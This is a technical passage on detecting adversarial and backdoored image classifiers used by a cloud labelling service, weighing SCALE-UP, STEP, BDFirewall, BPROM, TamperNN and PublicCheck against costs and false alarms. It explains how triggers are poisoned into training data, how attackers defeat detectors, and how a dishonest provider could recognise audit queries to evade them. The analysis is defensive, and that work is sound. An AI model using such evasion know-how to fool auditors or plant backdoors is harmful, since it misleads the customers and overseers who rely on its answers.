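All five systems work from the pictures, and the 2026 system also uses the scores. None needs the target model's weights or internal features, so the detection company could run Blacklight on the marketplace's own uploads. A month's fingerprints would take up only 2 gigabytes, and the company could link similar pictures to a seller, which the provider cannot do. It would catch a seller who kept uploading new versions of the same photograph, but not one who experimented through a separate account with the provider.

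| | Independent detector | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Queries it sees | The marketplace's | Every customer's |
| Whom it can identify | The seller | The account holder |
| View of the model | Answers only | Everything |
| Knowledge of banned goods | Yes | No, unless the marketplace shares its list |
| Picture perfected on the provider's service | Sees only the finished file | Can detect the attempts |
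| Picture made on a surrogate and sent once | May detect it from the picture and answers | Has no trail, but can retrain or inspect internal features |
| Unaltered picture that the model misreads | May notice if a second model disagrees | Has no trail |
| Cost of a check | Computing time, or up to 19 extra calls | A few milliseconds and about 2 kilobytes of storage with Blacklight |
| Reason to stay silent | False alarms annoy its client | Alarms expose weaknesses in its own model |

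Suppose that 60% of altered photographs come from sellers who test them on the provider's service, and that the provider stops 90% of these. Suppose also that the detection company catches half of all altered photographs, regardless of how the sellers made them. The provider alone would stop 54% of all altered photographs, the company alone 50%, and the two together 77%. Of every 23 photographs that got through, 20 would have been made without querying the service. If every seller switched to surrogates, the provider's monitor would stop none of the photographs, and the combined rate would fall to 50%.

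The provider could partly fill that gap with single-image methods that read internal features, but Gao and colleagues found that even the strongest of these was weaker against images prepared on other models.

The two detectors could also conflict, since Blacklight might reject some of the company's 19 altered copies of each photograph. The provider could agree to exempt copies that the company marks as tests. Exempting the marketplace's whole account would be a mistake, because the monitor would then also ignore a seller who kept uploading new versions of a photograph.

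Cooperation between the provider and the marketplace would work best if each shared what only it could see. The provider could warn the marketplace when a photograph closely resembled recent queries from another account, without identifying that account. The marketplace could then hold the photograph and check the seller's other listings. It could also send the provider confirmed examples to compare with its query history. The provider would have to limit who received the warnings, since a seller with an ordinary account could use them to learn which pictures had been flagged.

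## When the model or the provider is the threat

The marketplace can share warnings and records with its provider only if the provider is honest and its model is sound. If either condition fails, the service might call a flick knife a bottle opener because someone built that mistake into the model, or because the provider is running a different model from the one it promised. The marketplace still bears the loss and the detection company still has only queries, but the answers it uses as evidence now come from a source it has reason to distrust.

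### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoored model gives a chosen label to pictures that contain a particular trigger, such as a small grid in one corner. To plant the backdoor, an attacker adds the trigger to some of the training pictures and usually changes their labels to the target label. If x is a training picture and t the trigger pattern, the poisoned picture is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mt,

where m runs from 0 to 1 at each pixel and sets how far the pattern replaces the picture. A model trained on the mixture learns to associate the pattern with the target label. Pictures without the trigger get their normal labels, so the marketplace could use the service for years without noticing anything.

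The provider may plant the backdoor itself. An honest provider may also create one by accident if it trains on poisoned data from a third party, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BDFirewall*. A seller who knows the trigger can then use it on every listing without needing a surrogate or practice queries.

The detection company can ask whether a given photograph carries a trigger, or whether the model contains a backdoor. Its consistency test for adversarial images is little help with either question. A triggered photograph often keeps its label unusually well when altered, so the test would rate it among the safest.

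### Looking for labels that change too little

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, turned this stability into a detection method that needs only hard labels:

1. Send the photograph x to the service and record its label, F(x).
2. Make five copies by multiplying every colour value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and cut off any value that exceeds the maximum.
3. Send the copies to the service.
4. Calculate the share that keep the original label:

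SPC(x) = (number of factors n with F(nx) = F(x)) / 5.

5. Flag the photograph if SPC(x) is above a threshold.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes white at the first step, and a factor of 11 turns everything above 0.09 white. An ordinary photograph of a lamp loses most of its shading, and its label often changes. A trigger made of pure black and white squares would not change, because black stays at 0 and white is already at the maximum. Other triggers do change, but earlier work had found that brightening a trigger did not weaken it and sometimes made it more effective. The knife photograph scores 1 if all five copies come back as "bottle opener", and the lamp scores 0.4 if two of its five copies keep their label.

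Guo and colleagues also offer a proof. They treat the network as a kernel regression, which labels a picture by averaging the training labels, giving more weight to similar training pictures. In that model, a scaled picture with the trigger keeps the target label as the number of poisoned training pictures approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers poison far fewer, so the proof helps motivate the method but doesn't guarantee that it works against them. The experiments are more reassuring, with an AUC above 95% for pictures whose trigger worked, even when the attacker had poisoned only 0.4% of the training data.

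The method's average AUC across six attacks was 92.8% on CIFAR-10 and 90.5% on a set of small ImageNet pictures. Using 100 clean pictures per class to correct for classes whose labels are naturally stable raised the averages only to 93.3% and 90.9%. At AWS's rates, five extra calls for each of a million photographs would raise the marketplace's monthly bill from $1,000 to $4,800.

Product photographs may cause more false alarms than research pictures. A very dark kettle on a white background looks much the same after scaling, so the service may give it the same label for reasons unrelated to any trigger. The threshold is even harder to set with only six possible scores than with 19 copies.

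An attacker who controls the training can defeat the method. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a model to give triggered pictures the target label but scaled copies of them their true labels. The AUC fell to 46.7%, slightly worse than guessing. However, adding a little random noise stopped this backdoor from working on many pictures, while only slightly affecting the ordinary backdoor. The company could therefore add a noise test, which would require more queries.

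In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured an AUC of 74.2% for SCALE-UP against a simple patch trigger on small ImageNet pictures, compared with 93.6% in the original study. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 78.8% on a backdoored model but 51.0% on a clean one. They concluded that one should check the model for a backdoor before checking individual pictures.

That conclusion is sensible, but the fall is less damaging than it looks. The trigger does nothing on a clean model, so missing it does the marketplace no harm. The important figure for a clean model is how many ordinary photographs the method flags, which an AUC does not give.

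### Testing for stability and fragility

Wang and colleagues published STEP, an audio detector, in March 2026. Its outside auditor sees only hard labels and has only some clean recordings to learn from. The auditor does not know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger sounds like or which label it produces.

STEP tests each recording in two ways. It mixes the recording with other speech, five times at each of three strengths. This mixing should change the label of a clean recording but may not overcome a trigger. STEP also applies 11 mild distortions, such as noise, echo or a change of speed. These should leave a clean recording's label alone but may break a delicate trigger. For each kind of test, a detector learns the normal pattern of label changes from clean recordings and scores departures from it. STEP then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies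 less among clean recordings.

STEP averaged an AUC of 97.92% across seven attacks on a speaker-recognition model. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it missed 4.54% of triggered recordings and flagged the same share of clean ones. A marketplace that checks a million photographs a month would get about 45,000 false alarms at that rate, so it would need a stricter threshold. The attackers had poisoned a large share of the training data, 20%.

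SCALE-UP scored 50.01% in the same tests. The speech models adjust every recording to a standard volume, so multiplying the signal did not change the answer. When Wang and colleagues used a speech model without this step, SCALE-UP scored above 98%. A cloud image service that corrected each picture's exposure might weaken SCALE-UP similarly, though it could not restore detail that scaling had already turned white. The detection company can't see from outside whether the service does this.

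An image version of STEP would blend each photograph with others and apply mild noise or compression. The 26 extra calls per photograph would cost the marketplace $17,400 a month at AWS's rates, and all the evidence that the method works comes from speech.

### Cleaning every picture

BDFirewall avoids test queries altogether, because Li and colleagues consider them too expensive for customers. It tries to remove any trigger before the photograph reaches the service, in three stages:

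1. For a patch that replaces part of the picture, one network marks the areas that look natural and another repaints the rest. The defender trains the first network on pictures with random patches, so it does not need to know the real trigger.
2. For a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, a network estimates the pattern and subtracts it. Denoising software normally removes noise and keeps the picture. This network treats the picture as the noise and keeps the pattern.
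3. For changes that are almost invisible, BDFirewall adds a little random noise to disrupt the trigger, then removes the noise in 20 steps with a diffusion model.

The order matters because the third and last stage blurs the edges that the first stage relies on. When Li and colleagues ran the last stage before the first, a simple patch trigger worked on 25–33% of pictures instead of 2.38%.

On CIFAR-10, 11 attacks succeeded 89.71% to 100% of the time without a defence, and at most 4.41% of the time after cleaning. But cleaning also lowered average accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.0% to 87.7%. On Imagenette, whose pictures are larger and closer to the marketplace's, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.8%. At a million photographs a month, a loss of 1.4 points would mean about 14,000 more wrong labels a month, which is a lot of added error if only a handful of sellers know a trigger. Training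 the cleaning networks on a different collection increased the loss on CIFAR-10 by another 5.3 points.

Like purifying adversarial images, cleaning hides the attempt from the marketplace. But it has an advantage against a dishonest provider, who has no test queries to recognise.

### Judging the whole model

*Prompting the Unseen* presents BPROM, a method that tests the model instead of the picture. It uses visual prompting, which gives an existing model a new task without changing its weights. The defender places a small picture from the new task inside a frame of coloured noise and adjusts the frame until the model classifies such pictures as well as possible.

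Huang and colleagues argue that a backdoored model is harder to adapt to a new task because the backdoor distorts the model's internal representation of images. Since a trigger can turn any class into the target class, the region of images that get the target label borders every other region.

To measure the difference, the defender trains about ten clean models and ten backdoored ones on a small set of clean pictures similar to the target model's training data. The defender fits a frame to each model and records the probabilities it returns for the same framed pictures, then trains a classifier on those probabilities to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The defender then fits a frame to the suspect model, using only queries, and gives its probabilities to the classifier.

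Huang and colleagues tested 30 clean and 30 backdoored models. The average AUC over eight attacks was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on traffic signs, although the classifier had seen only one kind of backdoor in training. On small ImageNet pictures, the individual AUCs average 97.9% and 99.2% for two model designs, although the text reports averages of 89.9% and 91.2%. The comparison with rival methods needs some caution because eight of the ten rivals have identical scores for two quite different attacks on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, which looks like an error.

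The method did less well in other tests in the study. When an attacker blended a faint pattern into 5% of CIFAR-10 training pictures, the backdoor worked 99.6% of the time, but the method's AUC was only 60.7%. The AUC rose to 93.3% when 10% of the pictures were poisoned. The method also does poorly on backdoors that send each class to a different wrong label.

The detection company could not easily use BPROM on a commercial service. BPROM needs the probability of every class, which these services do not return, and clean pictures resembling the provider's training data. Training 20 shadow models took 4.8 hours for a ten-class task, and would take much longer for a service with thousands of labels. If the company found a backdoor, it could not remove it, so the marketplace would have to change provider or check every photograph for triggers.

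### Is this the promised model?

A provider might also promise one model and run another, perhaps a cheaper one. Checking for this means comparing the service's answers to some inputs with the genuine model's answers, which requires no theory of how backdoors behave.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, call such inputs markers. The model's owner chooses them before deployment, records the labels and keeps the set secret. If any marker later gets a different label, someone has changed the model. Suppose each marker has a probability p of changing label, independently of the others. The chance that s markers reveal the change is

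c = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ, so s must be at least ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For a 99% chance of detection, the owner needs seven markers if p is 50% and 459 if p is 1%. (The paper rounds these down to 6 and 458.)

Ordinary test pictures make poor markers of alteration because anyone who alters a model tries to keep its accuracy. In Le Merrer and Trédan's tests on handwritten digits, fewer than 2% of such pictures changed label after four common kinds of alteration. Inputs near the border between two labels are much more sensitive, since a small change to the model can move the border past them. On one network, about 80% of these markers changed label when the owner set the smallest weights to zero.

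Making border markers this way requires the model's weights, but pictures of random black and white pixels also worked fairly well without any knowledge of the model. After an attacker planted a backdoor in a digit classifier, 45.6% of the random pictures changed label, compared with 5.2% of ordinary digits. Ten random pictures would reveal that change 99.8% of the time, compared with about 42% for ten ordinary digits.

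Someone who sees only a model's labels cannot detect a change that leaves every label the same. When Le Merrer and Trédan removed only the smallest weights from a network, its accuracy stayed at 98.49% and they found no input whose label had changed.

*PublicCheck* is meant to give customers the same ability without access to the weights. An autoencoder turns a picture into a short code, which the software alters, for example to change texture or colour, until the rebuilt picture lies close to a border between classes. On average, one such picture revealed an altered model 59% of the time, and two did so 95% of the time. Five revealed every change in the main tests, which covered three kinds of backdoor as well as compression. If the software starts from pictures of only one class, it needs seven rebuilt pictures.

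### Who has the right answers?

In *PublicCheck*, the model's developer gives a copy of the model to an independent server that both sides trust. The server makes test pictures, records the genuine model's outputs for them, and sells the pictures and outputs to customers in small sets. This works when the developer and the host are different companies. The marketplace buys its labels from a company that both develops and hosts the model, so nobody outside that company has a genuine copy to compare with.

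Without a copy, the marketplace can record the service's answers today and compare them with next month's. A difference would show that the service had changed, but the provider may have released an improved model. The comparison also wouldn't reveal that the provider had been running the wrong model from the start. Commercial services usually promise "label detection" and no particular model, so it is hard to say what the wrong model would be.

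The provider could deposit a copy of the model with an independent server, but the server would have to decode and rescale pictures exactly as the service does. Otherwise, a picture near a border could get a different label from the same model. Le Merrer and Trédan say that false alarms cannot happen if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. That is true of their set-up, but a cloud service may run on several kinds of hardware that round numbers slightly differently, and the best markers are the most likely to be affected.

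The deposited copy may itself contain a backdoor. The service would then pass every test because it really was running the promised model.

### When the provider recognises the tests

A dishonest provider need not let a test reach the altered model. If it can tell which queries are tests, it can send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper or backdoored one. The methods differ a good deal in what they would reveal:

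| Method | Test queries | What the provider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE-UP (Guo and colleagues) | 5 per photograph | Increasingly bright copies of one picture |
| STEP (Wang and colleagues) | 26 per recording | Many variants of one recording |
| BPROM (Huang and colleagues) | Repeated queries to fit the frame | Small pictures inside frames of noise |
| Markers (Le Merrer and Trédan) | 7–459 for the values of p above | Random pixels, or ordinary-looking pictures near a border |
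| *PublicCheck* | 5–7 per check | Possibly nothing, if the disguise works |
| BDFirewall (Li and colleagues) | None | No tests to notice |

Suppose the provider recognises each test with probability r and answers it honestly. The chance of detection falls to

1 − (1 − (1 − r)p)ˢ.

If a user sends five of the *PublicCheck* pictures, each with a 59% chance of revealing the change, the chance of detecting it is about 99% if the provider recognises none of them as tests. If the provider recognises 90% of such pictures, the chance falls to 26%. It may be lower still, because a provider that recognised one test could answer every query from that account honestly for the next hour.

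*PublicCheck* puts the most effort into disguising its test pictures. It compares each one with real pictures of the same class, using a measure of similarity as people perceive it, and keeps only those within the normal range for that class. About 25% pass, compared with 1% for an older method. Each set is for a single user and a limited time, so a provider cannot collect old tests and prepare answers. The server can keep producing new sets because it adds fresh random changes each time.

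A test picture that looks ordinary to a person may still be easy for a trained network to recognise. *PublicCheck* considers a provider that has obtained up to 2,000 leaked test pictures per class and uses them to train a classifier to spot others, or to retrain the altered model to answer test pictures correctly. It suggests extra filters, including one that discards pictures such a classifier would recognise. But the classifier and the filter could each be improved in response to the other. The test pictures must also resemble the customer's usual queries, since five portraits would stand out in a kitchenware marketplace's traffic.

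Even more simply, a provider that controls its own software can run the genuine model and add a rule that returns "bottle opener" whenever a picture contains the exact trigger. The model's decision boundaries don't change, so markers and *PublicCheck* would find nothing unless a test picture happened to contain the trigger. SCALE-UP would probably fail too, because scaling could alter the trigger enough that the rule no longer applied. BDFirewall might still help by removing the trigger, but not if the provider chose to return false labels for particular pictures that have no trigger.

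Instead of sending special tests, the marketplace could let the provider label a month's photographs as usual, then compare a random sample of those labels with reference answers. The provider would have to return its labels without knowing which ones the marketplace will check. Any one ordinary photograph is unlikely to reveal tampering, but the marketplace has plenty of them. If 100 of its million photographs carried a trigger, a random sample of 46,000 would have a 99% chance of including at least one.

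Reference answers are again hard to obtain. A trusted server running a genuine copy of the model could supply them cheaply, but they would be no help if the copy had the same backdoor. An unrelated vision model probably wouldn't share the backdoor, but its labels would differ from the service's on many harmless photographs. Employees could label the sample by hand, but at the speed and pay assumed earlier for reviewers, this would cost about $7,700, more than seven times what the marketplace pays the provider for all of its labels.
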